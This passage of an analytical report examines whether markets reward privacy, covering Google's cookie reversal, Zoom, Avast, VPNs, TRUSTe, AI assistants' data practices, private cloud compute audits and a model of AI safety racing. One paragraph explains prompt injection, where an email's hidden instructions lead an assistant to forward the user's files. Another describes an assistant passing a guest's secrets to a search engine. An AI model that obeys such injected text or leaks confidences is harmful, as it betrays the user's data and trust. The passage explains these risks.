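| January 2021 | The CMA opens an investigation |
| February 2022 | The CMA accepts binding commitments from Google |
| July 2022 | Google postpones the end of cookies to late 2024 |
| January 2024 | Chrome restricts third-party cookies for 1 percent of users |
| April 2024 | Google drops the 2024 deadline |
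| July 2024 | Google decides to keep the cookies but ask users whether to restrict them |
| April 2025 | Google drops the plan to ask users |
| October 2025 | Google retires most of the Sandbox, and the CMA releases it from its commitments |
| January 2026 | Chrome starts phasing out six Sandbox tools, with removal due in August |

The choice Google proposed in July 2024 could have protected many people. If Chrome users had responded as American iPhone users did to Apple's prompt, almost two thirds would have refused tracking. Users can still block third-party cookies, but only by changing Chrome's settings.

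Google's Anthony Chavez said the company retired the tools partly because of "low levels of adoption" (Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). Only five of the 13 main tools ever appeared on more than 11.7 percent of the pages Chrome users loaded. But use of the tools grew in 2023, when the end of cookies seemed close, and levelled off by the third quarter of 2024, when Google abandoned the plan to end them. Advertisers had little reason to rebuild their systems around a substitute while cookies still worked. Meta also cited low use when it removed encryption from Instagram, after making the option hard to find.

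One of the surviving tools, User-Agent Client Hints, may make fingerprinting easier. Chrome had shortened the User-Agent string, a line of text in which a browser describes itself and the device, but this tool lets websites request the missing details, and Chrome grants every request. Websites use the tool on 62 percent of page loads, and its most widespread users include tracking and advertising software from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Beugin and colleagues say that trackers are abusing it for fingerprinting, but their data show only who requests the details, not how the details are used.

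### What removing cookies would have cost

Google had more to lose from blocking cookies than Apple or Mozilla, because it runs a huge business placing advertisements on other companies' websites. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) shows the size of the potential loss. Google kept cookies for one group of Chrome browsers, turned them off for another, and replaced them with the Sandbox tools for a third. With the tools, websites earned 27 percent less per advertisement through Google Ad Manager than with cookies, and 15 percent less through Google AdSense. Without the tools, the losses would have been about 40 and 18 percent.

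Other firms ran their own tests, and the CMA put the typical loss at around 30 percent even with the Sandbox. The advertising company Criteo claimed a 60 percent loss in *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements*. Criteo had an interest in keeping cookies, because it specialises in showing people products they have already looked at, which depends heavily on tracking. All these figures may overstate the long-run loss, because advertisers in a small test can move their spending to the many users who still have cookies, which they couldn't do if Chrome blocked cookies for everyone.

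Removing cookies might still have helped Google gain ground on its rivals. The CMA found some evidence that it would hurt advertising on Google's own services less than advertising on other websites, though YouTube lost far more than search. In Google's test, the company's advertising services also won more ad space on browsers without cookies, while rival buyers won less. The CMA gave this result little weight because few rivals had begun using the Sandbox tools. Lost advertising revenue therefore only partly explains Google's retreat.

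Websites had a simpler reason to resist. Of the three browsers, only Chrome had enough users to threaten most websites' business by blocking cookies. Suppose 65 percent of a news site's visitors use Chrome and 17 percent use Safari, and blocking cookies cuts the advertising revenue from each visitor by 30 percent. Blocking in Safari would cost the site about 5 percent of its advertising revenue, while blocking in Chrome would cost about 20 percent.

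### The competition authority's part

Competition law made it harder for Google to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. The CMA (2025) explained that Google's plan could have restricted tracking by other companies while Google kept its own ability to track. The authority also feared that Google would favour its own advertising services and deny Chrome users real choice over their data. Google had to consult its rivals, treat them equally and let the authority monitor its plans, but the authority never found that Google had broken the law and did not forbid it to remove the cookies.

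Google also promised to limit how its advertising businesses used data once it removed third-party cookies. The limit had a good purpose, since without it Google could have become one of the few companies still able to track people widely. But because the limit would have applied only after Google removed the cookies, Google avoided it by leaving Chrome users exposed to other trackers. No competition rule pushed Google to protect them.

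All fifteen organisations that responded to the CMA's 2025 consultation opposed releasing Google from its commitments, mostly because they feared that it would change its mind about cookies or favour its own services. MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments* quotes the co-founder of Movement for an Open Web, which brought the original complaint, calling the decision "a victory for the Open Web". Google cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, regulators and advertisers when it dropped its plan to ask users about cookies, according to Hunton's *Google announces next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections*. Regulatory delay can't fully explain why Google kept cookies, because it could have blocked them under the CMA's supervision and chose not to.

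### Did stronger protection win users?

Google was able to back out partly because its users did not leave. StatCounter, which estimates browser use from visits to a large sample of websites, put Firefox at roughly 6 percent of worldwide page views in 2017. Firefox's share was between 4 and 5 percent when it turned on blocking for everyone in 2019, and between 2 and 3 percent in 2025. Safari's share moved between about 14 and 20 percent without a lasting rise, while Chrome's grew from a little over half to at least two thirds.

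These figures probably miss some of the most privacy-conscious people, because ad blockers can stop the code StatCounter uses to count visits. Firefox was already shrinking before 2019 as people moved from computers to phones, where it has never been popular, and it might have lost more users without its protections. But if many people had been choosing browsers for privacy, its decline should at least have slowed.

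iPhones come with Safari and most Android phones come with Chrome, so a browser's share on phones depends heavily on which phones people buy. As a result, Safari protects hundreds of millions of people who never compared browsers, and even more people are exposed to tracking because their phones came with Chrome.

Windows computers come with Microsoft's Edge, so preinstallation can't explain Chrome's lead on them. Both browsers accept third-party cookies, but Edge blocks many known trackers by default and Chrome has no such blocking. Most Windows users still install Chrome. They may prefer its speed, its links to their Google accounts or its familiarity, and few of them are likely to know how the two browsers differ on tracking.

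## False privacy claims: Zoom, Avast, VPNs and privacy seals

Few people know what their browser blocks, but researchers regularly test it. Other privacy claims were false for years before anyone outside the company checked them. The video-meeting company Zoom advertised a kind of encryption it did not provide, and the antivirus company Avast sold the browsing histories of people who had trusted it to protect them.

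### Zoom's encryption

From at least June 2016, Zoom told customers that they could secure all their meetings with end-to-end encryption, according to the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020). But Zoom's servers held the keys, so the company could have watched the meetings. The FTC alleged that Zoom could do this but did not allege that it had.

Zoom also claimed to use 256-bit keys when it used 128-bit ones. This mattered much less, because a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for anyone to try. Zoom also left some customers' recorded meetings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days before moving them to the secure storage the customers had paid for.

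In July 2018 Zoom secretly installed a small program on 3.8 million Macs through an update it described as minor bug fixes. The program bypassed a new Safari prompt that required users to confirm before a link opened another app. It stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom, and could reinstall Zoom without the user's permission. Apple removed the program a year later.

Journalists reported in March 2020 that Zoom's meetings were not end-to-end encrypted, nearly four years after Zoom first claimed they were. Zoom had more than 600,000 paying customers in 2019, but most were small businesses, which rarely employ anyone who could test such a claim. The pandemic then made Zoom widely known and brought closer scrutiny, according to ITPro's *Zoom settles with the FTC over 'deceptive' encryption claims*.

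There is no sign that users left in large numbers. The FTC put Zoom's user base at 10 million in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020, after the reports. These figures probably count a person once for each meeting they joined in a day, but that doesn't explain a thirtyfold rise. By November, Zoom had nearly four times as many customers with ten or more employees as a year earlier. People urgently needed video calls in 2020, so the growth doesn't prove that they didn't care about encryption, and Zoom might have grown even faster without the scandal.

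Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner who voted against the settlement with Zoom, thought that deception had helped the company succeed. That is plausible for the businesses that chose Zoom before the pandemic, since comparison guides covered encryption. It is less plausible for the families and schools that arrived later, because many joined after the press had exposed the false encryption claim.

Zoom eventually built real end-to-end encryption and announced a technical preview in October 2020, though the settlement did not require it, according to mTelehealth's *Zoom lied to users about end-to-end encryption for years, FTC says*. Zoom left the feature off by default, so it protected only people who turned it on.

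### Avast's sale of browsing histories

Avast told customers that its software would protect their privacy by blocking other companies from tracking them. Meanwhile, its antivirus program and browser extensions recorded the websites they visited, and a subsidiary called Jumpshot sold the records to more than 100 other companies, according to the FTC. Customers were unlikely to notice, because security software has a legitimate reason to look at the pages people open.

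The records included a unique identifier for each browser, the sites visited, the times of the visits, the device type and the location, according to Techyes. These records can identify someone without containing their name. If one browser opens the same company's staff login page every weekday and the same person's social media profile every evening, it isn't hard to guess whose it is.

The practice began in 2014 or earlier. In December 2019 Mozilla removed four Avast extensions over privacy concerns, according to Advanze's *FTC bans Avast from selling user data to ad agencies*. In January 2020 the news sites Motherboard and PCMag published a joint investigation, and Avast soon closed Jumpshot. One of the journalists who exposed the practice also wrote 404 Media's *FTC Fines Avast $16.5 Million For Selling Browsing Data Harvested by Antivirus*.

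The FTC announced its case in February 2024, four years after Jumpshot closed. Avast had to pay $16.5 million, delete the data and stop selling browsing data for advertising. Jumpshot probably took in more than that. With 100 buyers, it would have needed an average of only $165,000 from each over about six years to match the payment, and Motherboard and PCMag reported that one marketing company had agreed to pay about $2 million for 2019 alone. Avast also lost the business itself, but that was because of the journalists' reporting.

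### What VPN advertisements promise

A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a device's internet traffic through the VPN company's server. This hides the sites a customer visits from their internet provider, which sees only an encrypted connection to that server, but the VPN company can see the sites instead. The customer is better off only if the VPN company deserves more trust than the internet provider.

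Websites can still recognise a VPN user who signs in, keeps cookies or has a distinctive browser. Yet 82 percent of users in a survey cited in *MVPNalyzer* (Wang, Ortwein and colleagues, 2026) believed that VPNs keep them anonymous.

Advertising may be one reason. Akgul, Roberts and colleagues, in *Investigating Influencer VPN Ads on YouTube*, took a random sample of about 86 million videos, or 1.4 percent of YouTube. They searched the English subtitles of those with at least 800 views for the word "VPN", and found 243 videos suitable for close study in which the creator promoted a VPN. Two researchers developed categories for the claims and checked that they applied them consistently.

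| Problem in the advertisement | Videos | Share of 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Describes protection in absolute terms that may overstate it | 154 | 63% |
| Doesn't properly disclose the sponsorship | 55 | 23% |
| Exaggerates the threat | 35 | 14% |
| Promises complete protection | 25 | 10% |
| Makes a false technical claim | 4 | 2% |

Few of the advertisements made outright false technical claims. More often, they made people think a VPN did more than it does. One promised viewers that they would never have to worry about anything on the internet again. Another 21 said a VPN protects passwords, although nearly all sites that ask for a password already encrypt the connection.

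The 243 videos had about 63 million views. Scaling up to all of YouTube gives an estimate of about 17,000 videos and 4.4 billion views, though some viewers will have skipped the advertisement.

It is hard to hold anyone responsible for these claims because the VPN company pays for the promotion but the video's creator makes the claims. Akgul and colleagues asked 14 companies for their instructions to creators, and only Surfshark supplied them. Some creators exaggerated beyond what Surfshark had written, and a company can benefit from such exaggeration without having made the claim itself.

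The same team then tested whether the advertisements change what people believe by comparing the YouTube viewing histories of 217 Americans with their answers to a questionnaire (*As Advertised?*, Akgul, 2024). People who had seen more VPN advertisements knew the brands better and believed more strongly in exaggerated online threats. Many participants held the misconceptions about VPNs that the advertisements spread, but those who had seen more advertisements were no more likely to hold them. These correlations don't show whether the advertisements frightened people or companies sponsored channels whose viewers were already worried.

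### What VPN apps do

Researchers have found faults in VPNs for at least ten years. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 study of 283 Android VPN apps and a later study of 62 commercial services, some of which leaked traffic or gave false locations for their servers.

Their own audit covers 281 Android apps that people can use without paying or creating an account. They connected each app to its server, opened 50 websites and recorded everything the phone sent.

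| Finding | Apps | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted known advertising or tracking addresses | 246 | 88% |
| Used connections that simple tests identify as a VPN | 169 | 60% |
| Sent the phone's advertising identifier | 76 | 27% |
| Sent some data without encryption | 61 | 22% |
| Leaked the user's browsing outside the protected connection | 29 | 10% |

The 29 leaking apps failed to keep users' traffic private, which is the purpose of a VPN. The count is probably low, because Wang and colleagues usually recorded a leak only if at least 90 percent of the websites they visited were visible. Five apps received their settings unencrypted. The researchers showed on their own phones that an attacker could alter these settings to send all of a user's traffic to the attacker's server.

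Some of the faults contradict what the apps advertise. Of the 169 apps whose connections were easy to identify, 110 claimed or implied that they could get around blocking. A censor can use the same simple tests to identify those connections and block them. But many of the other faults look like carelessness, and an app that contacts advertisers may still hide browsing from the internet provider. The audit also leaves out services that require a subscription, so it can't show whether the brands that sponsor YouTube videos do better.

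Mixon-Baca, Knockel and Crandall (2025), in *Hidden Links*, looked for VPN companies that hid who owned them. From the 100 most downloaded VPN apps, they excluded those from American companies and picked 13 companies that looked deceptive. They found three groups of apps, with more than 700 million downloads in total, that shared code, servers or passwords even though they came from supposedly separate companies. In two groups, the same password was built into every copy of an app, so anyone who extracted it could decrypt other users' traffic when the app used one common type of connection. Because the researchers chose suspicious companies, their results show how serious the problem can be but not how common it is.

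Buyers get little reliable help in choosing a VPN. Users rely heavily on ranking websites, but six of the nine VPN companies that researchers interviewed said these rankings were largely about money, according to the IETF presentation *Investigating the VPN Ecosystem through the Lens of Security, Privacy, and Usability* (2024). Google marks some VPN apps as "Verified" in its store, but several apps with faults carried the badge, according to GoTrust's *Study Finds Major Security and Privacy Flaws in Popular Free Android VPN*.

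### Privacy seals

Outside certification is the obvious remedy for a lemons market. Websites tried this in the late 1990s, when companies such as TRUSTe began selling them privacy seals. In 1999 the FTC endorsed seals as an alternative to regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether the seals identified trustworthy sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visits websites, signs up with a new email address to see how much junk mail arrives, and installs any programs on offer to check for spyware. He checked about half a million popular websites against the certifiers' membership lists.

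| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Most sites with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, but untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have one as trustworthy sites. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less.

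Economists call this adverse selection, where an offer mostly attracts the people its provider least wants. Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year, about the most that TRUSTe charged, and persuades 1,000 more visitors to sign up. An honest site that earns $5 from each would lose $3,000 by buying the seal. A site that also sells its visitors' email addresses might earn $12 from each and would gain $4,000. If the certifier doesn't check carefully, only the dishonest site buys the seal.

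TRUSTe did little checking and relied mainly on websites' descriptions of their own practices. The sites it certified paid its fees. It had revoked only two seals in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. In 2004 it cleared the company Gratis Internet after complaints from users. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million people, contrary to its privacy policy.

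Edelman also found that the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members grew from zero in 1998, when there were a few dozen, to 3.4 percent of about 1,550 in January 2006. (This is lower than 5.4 percent because it includes less popular sites.) He judged past members by how they behaved in 2006, so the trend is reliable only if sites didn't change much. The trend fits his explanation that early, reputable members made the seal valuable and less reputable sites then bought it to benefit from its reputation.

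TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a certifier can turn away some bad applicants and still approve a group that is worse than average.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor's tests differed from TRUSTe's rules. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules, so some of the 50 sites may have deserved their seals on TRUSTe's terms. But few visitors would have understood the seal that way. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he had some interest in showing that its data were useful. Having more features to test may explain part of why certified sites failed more often, but those with TRUSTe seals still did worse, by a smaller margin, when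 he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, checked applicants more thoroughly. Its members did better than average, though with only three failures the difference could be due to chance. But BBBOnLine approved applicants slowly, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe's seal, which was easier to get, attracted more websites.

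### Deception law as a check

American law forbids companies from deceiving customers. This lets the FTC act on a false privacy claim even where no privacy law applies, but in these cases it acted late.

| Case | Problem began | Who exposed it, and when | What the FTC obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 2016 | Journalists, 2020 | No payment (2020) |
| Avast | 2014 or earlier | Mozilla and journalists, 2019–20 | $16.5 million (2024) |
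| TRUSTe | About 1999 | Edelman, 2006 | $200,000 (2014) |

TRUSTe's payment was for a different deception. The FTC alleged that from 2006 to 2013 it skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised. The payment came to at most $200 per skipped review, while a seal could cost a website thousands of dollars a year.

Customers did not expose any of the three, although thousands of TRUSTe's customers had complained. Chopra wrote that many FTC privacy cases began with press coverage of findings by technical experts, especially security researchers. He wanted the agency to hire more engineers so that it could examine popular products before something went wrong.

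The FTC usually can't fine a company for deceiving people the first time. It obtains an order that forbids further deception, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it, up to $43,280 per violation in Zoom's case. Zoom's order lasts 20 years and requires a security programme. Chopra objected that it gave customers no refunds, no release from long contracts and no notice that Zoom had misled them. The three commissioners in the majority replied that a court was unlikely to grant much more, and that a quick settlement would protect users sooner.

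In 2021 Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to settle users' lawsuits over its privacy and security, about 3 percent of its $2.65 billion revenue in the first year of the pandemic. Its gain from the false encryption claim is unknown, but if the claim had persuaded even one customer in 20 to choose Zoom, it would have brought in more revenue that year than the settlement cost.

Deception law works best against specific claims. The FTC could show that Zoom's encryption claims were false because "end-to-end" has an accepted meaning and a 128-bit key is easy to tell from a 256-bit one. Zoom's assurance that it took security seriously would be much harder to disprove. A company worried about the law can therefore protect itself by making vaguer claims, which also tell buyers less.

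Zoom's order also requires an independent assessor to review its security every two years. Chopra doubted that such reviews work, because the FTC said Facebook had seriously violated a 2012 order while the accounting firm PwC was assessing it under that order. The FTC must approve Zoom's assessor, but Zoom hires it, just as websites hired TRUSTe.

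## Privacy claims for AI assistants

Customers could not see that Zoom's servers held the keys to their meetings. Users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have the same problem, because the models run mostly on the companies' servers. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a system that lets a phone check what software a server is running before sending it anything personal. These systems support a stronger privacy claim than a written policy does, but they cover only some of what people do with assistants.

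### What assistants collect

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that people reveal more about themselves in a conversation than in a search box or a form. They also upload documents, photos and voice recordings, and some assistants store names and preferences for later chats. All of this is first-party data, so Apple's tracking prompt and browsers that block trackers don't restrict it.

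Developers also want chats for training. They say they have already scraped as much English text as they can from the web, so customers' conversations are a valuable new source. Competition to build the best model therefore gives each company a reason to collect more.

King and colleagues examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates have nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find the documents shown at sign-up. All six companies appear to train on chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some don't, and some keep chats indefinitely. Four appear to include children's chats. OpenAI's rules were spread over at least six documents, which makes them harder for users to check. The study covers what the documents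 allow, so it can't show how much of this the companies do.

### Policies that change

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Anthropic's new terms allow training unless the user opts out. King and colleagues published in the same month, so their count of six probably reflects the new terms.

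According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow training on their chats, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The training switch in the pop-up was on by default. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and 30 days otherwise. It may still process some content from users who opt out, such as conversations flagged for safety review.

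A company with a more private default dropped it and adopted its rivals' default, which is the opposite of what the unravelling argument predicts. Users who read the pop-up could keep roughly the old terms with one tap, but the new default applied to everyone who clicked through.

Google's terms were similar. When EFF examined Gemini in 2025, Google stored conversations by default, allowed human reviewers to read them and used them for training. If users switched this off, Google still stored their chats for 72 hours.

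A court can also force a company to break a privacy promise. OpenAI had told users it would erase deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025 an American court ordered it to keep them, because the *New York Times* and other publishers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats after that September, but the court later ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Signal is less exposed to such orders because it keeps almost no data.

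Companies can also use chats to choose advertisements. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, choosing them partly by the topic of the conversation, and said that advertisers would not see the chats. Meta does the same with conversations with its AI. Both can profit from what people confide without passing it to anyone. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's plan with a Super Bowl advertisement promising to keep Claude free of advertising. This was direct competition on how companies use conversations, but the promise is a company policy that Anthropic could change, as it had changed its training default a few months earlier.

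### How a phone can check a server

The simplest protection is to run the model on the phone, so that the request never leaves the device. But phones can run only small models. A large model runs on a server, which in practice must decrypt the request to process it, and this rules out the end-to-end encryption that messengers use. In theory a server could compute on data that stays encrypted, but the known methods are far too slow for AI.

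Private cloud processing is a compromise. The server's processor isolates the model's software from the rest of the machine, including the company's own administrators. It also calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the checksum with a key built into the chip. The phone compares the checksum with a list of approved versions and, if it matches one, encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. The server answers and then deletes the data.

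Three companies offer versions of this.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that run the model | Apple's, and Nvidia's since June 2026 | Google's | Nvidia's |
| What outsiders can inspect | Every version of the server software, and a public log | Checksums of the server software | A log kept by another company, and published audits |
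| What users must still trust | Apple's chips and phones | Google as a whole | The chips, their physical security and the WhatsApp app |

Apple's design, described in *Private Cloud Compute*, gives outsiders the most to examine. Apple commits to publishing each version of the server software within 90 days of logging it. A malicious version could run for up to 90 days before researchers could examine it, but Apple could not remove it from the log without leaving a trace.

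Apple also makes it hard to spy on a particular person. Another company's relay hides the phone's internet address, and the phone encrypts each request for only a few servers. If there were 1,000 servers and each request were encrypted for a random five, an attacker who controlled one server could read at most one request in 200. To read half of one person's requests, the attacker would need to control about 130 servers, which would be much easier to notice.

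In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres to run more demanding tasks. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, iPhones will trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever the server is. But Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users had less protection than the full design provides.

Google announced its system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, said that no one but the user would be able to access personal data, "not even Google". Three days earlier, consultants from the security firm NCC Group had completed a report for Google, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that the system protects well against rogue employees, but that data could still be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides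 to do so". They considered this unavoidable because Google makes the chips. At that point Google published checksums of its software, but it was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the evidence that servers send to phones.

The same caveat applies to Apple, which makes both the phone and most of the hardware the phone checks. Meta would find it harder to cheat through hardware alone because it depends on AMD and Nvidia for chips, but it still writes the app. The internet company Cloudflare keeps the log for WhatsApp's message summaries, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025).

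### What the auditors found

Checks like these can fail while appearing to work. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One problem was that the server loaded a settings file after the processor had calculated the checksum. An insider at Meta could have used the file to run code that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the server as genuine.

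In another, the server's proof of identity didn't include anything specific to the current connection, so someone who broke into a server once could have reused its proof indefinitely to impersonate it. Meta fixed both problems. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

Apple's system has had flaws too. The program that sets up each server chose how to unpack a file by looking only at its first four bytes, according to Cyber Security News, and a malicious file could exploit this. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, states that an attacker with privileged access to the network might have been able to obtain sensitive information. Outside researchers found the flaw, and a later release fixed it.

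This is much better than the Zoom case, in which a false claim stood for nearly four years. Meta and Google hired their own auditors, as Zoom hires its assessor. But Apple also lets researchers it has not hired examine its software, so it matters less who pays the auditor.

### Assistants sold on encryption

Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched an assistant called Lumo in July 2025 and advertises its encryption. Proton stores saved chats under keys that only the user controls, and says it keeps no logs and does not train on conversations. A thief or a court that obtained the stored chats could not read them. But Lumo's servers have to decrypt each question to answer it, and during that time users have to trust Proton to keep its promises. Proton has less reason to break them because it sells subscriptions rather than advertising.

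Meta made a stronger claim in May 2026 when it launched Incognito Chat, which uses Private Processing for conversations with Meta AI. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) points out that other apps' incognito modes still let the companies running them see the questions and answers. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to ordinary chats with Meta AI. Users have to start an Incognito Chat each time, so by default Meta can still read their conversations and use them for advertising.

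eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an assistant when even its maker can't see the chats. Child-safety groups raised a similar objection to encrypted messages on Instagram. Private processing doesn't prevent all safeguards, since Google's system filters the model's answers automatically inside the protected servers. But staff can't go back and investigate a conversation that has left no record.

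### When the assistant acts

Private processing protects data from the company that runs the model, but an assistant that books tables, searches the web or sends messages also has to pass information to others. In Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), Matthew Green imagines an assistant planning a business dinner. The assistant reads the user's messages and learns that one guest has an allergy and is having an affair. It might then send a search engine a list of thirty facts about the guests, because that is the quickest way to find a suitable restaurant.

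Even if the server worked perfectly, the search company would still learn the guests' secrets. If that company also designed the assistant and sells advertising, it has little reason to limit what the assistant reveals. Green thinks Apple's system is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from accessing the data it processes. The dinner example may not fit Siri exactly. A commenter on the post said, without giving sources, that Apple's assistant has no direct access to the internet.

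Strangers can exploit assistants too. Someone might send an email containing hidden instructions to forward the user's files, and an assistant that reads the email may follow them. This attack, known as prompt injection, requires an assistant that can see private data, read text from outsiders and send messages, as useful personal assistants can.

### Signal and assistants that read the screen

In November 2026 Signal began blocking the assistants built into phones from reading its users' conversations. Siri and Gemini can read the screen to answer questions, and may copy the text of a message to a database on the phone or to a remote server. Signal's encryption doesn't prevent this, because a message has to be decrypted on the phone for its recipient to read it.

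On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots inside the app, which stops Siri from reading the screen. On Android, it turns on a similar protection when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, according to *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (Pogorelec, 2026). The protection is on by default (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*).

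Signal's block on screenshots also stops users from capturing their own chats unless they turn it off. When Signal blocked Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that regularly photographs the screen, it acknowledged that such blocks can interfere with software for people with impaired vision. An assistant could still read files stored on the device, and Signal can't reliably block screenshots on Macs or cover every Android phone. Cluley writes in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* that other companies' assistants, such as Meta's Muse, can gain access through accessibility permissions that users grant during setup.

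If one member of a group chat turns the block off, that person's assistant may copy messages from people who kept it on. The harm is smaller if the assistant's maker uses private processing, but Signal objects that the maker still decides which guarantees to offer.

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give apps a documented way to deny AI assistants access. Apple's tracking prompt mostly restricts other companies, but a similar rule for assistants would limit Apple's own. Only Apple or a government could impose that rule on the iPhone. Signal's users chose a private messenger, but its protection now depends partly on companies they may not have chosen for privacy.

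### Do people choose assistants for privacy?

There is little direct evidence about AI assistants. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025 and more than half of the American chatbot market, while training on consumers' chats by default. The default did not prevent its growth, but all the largest American rivals soon had the same default, so someone who disliked it had few well-known alternatives. Anthropic asked every existing user to choose whether to allow training, so it holds the nearest equivalent to the refusal rates that Kraft and colleagues measured for Apple's tracking prompt. The two sets of figures would still be hard to compare, because Apple's prompt made refusing as easy as agreeing, while Anthropic's switch was already set to allow training.

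Meta's launch of Incognito Chat is weak evidence of demand for private conversations. Meta evidently expects some people to want them, but PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) reports that the company also faced legal and regulatory pressure over its data practices at the time.

The clearest evidence that privacy affects what AI companies offer is how they treat business customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise not to train on business customers' data by default, and the court order on ChatGPT logs exempted OpenAI's enterprise customers. Business customers have trade secrets to protect, lawyers to read the contract and enough money at stake to go elsewhere. Someone asking a free chatbot about a medical symptom has none of these and usually gets the less private default.

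## Safety as a selling point for AI companies

Business customers get better privacy terms from AI companies because they can insist on them. Some developers hope that customers will reward safety in the same way. Safety covers the customer's own data, but it also means that a model won't help someone build a biological weapon and won't break into computers while carrying out a task. Anthropic has made safety central to its brand, much as Apple has with privacy, and argues that its example makes other developers safer.

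### The race to the top

Anthropic (2026) calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen rather than weaken their safeguards. As in the argument for competition on privacy, a leading developer with strict safeguards wins customers, and its rivals then copy the safeguards.

*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a critique of the idea, accepts that competition fixes some faults. When a model is unreliable, customers complain, its developer hurries to repair it, and rivals have to match the fix. But this works for faults that customers notice, and a model that would help a stranger design a pathogen causes its other customers no trouble.

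### Why a race can make everyone less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the opposite outcome. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster, so a level of 0.8 means a 20 percent chance of disaster. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

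Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own ability or the other's. The table shows what one team gains by cutting its safety by 0.05 while the other team's safety stays the same.

| Safety level of both teams | Payoff if neither cuts | Payoff to a team that cuts by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.521 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.412 |
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.302 |
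| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.247 |

The cut raises the team's chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent, which is worth the extra danger until both teams have reduced their precautions to 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's payoff is half what it would have been if both had taken full precautions. Neither team can recover that loss alone, because becoming more careful by itself mainly lowers its chance of winning.

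With *n* teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*), or zero if that is negative. Four teams would face a 75 percent chance, or 50 percent if they minded losing only half as much. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if both teams know each other's ability, because the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead.

Armstrong and colleagues left out customers, but they are easy to add. If safety attracts customers, and their money buys enough computing power to make up for a share *b* of the speed that a careful team loses, the chance of disaster becomes 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n* × (1 − *b*)).

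| Share of lost speed that customers make up | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| A quarter | 33% | 67% |
| Half | 0% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 0% | 0% |

Whether companies race to the top or the bottom on safety therefore depends on how much of its cost customers repay. The share needed for a race to the top rises with the number of competitors.

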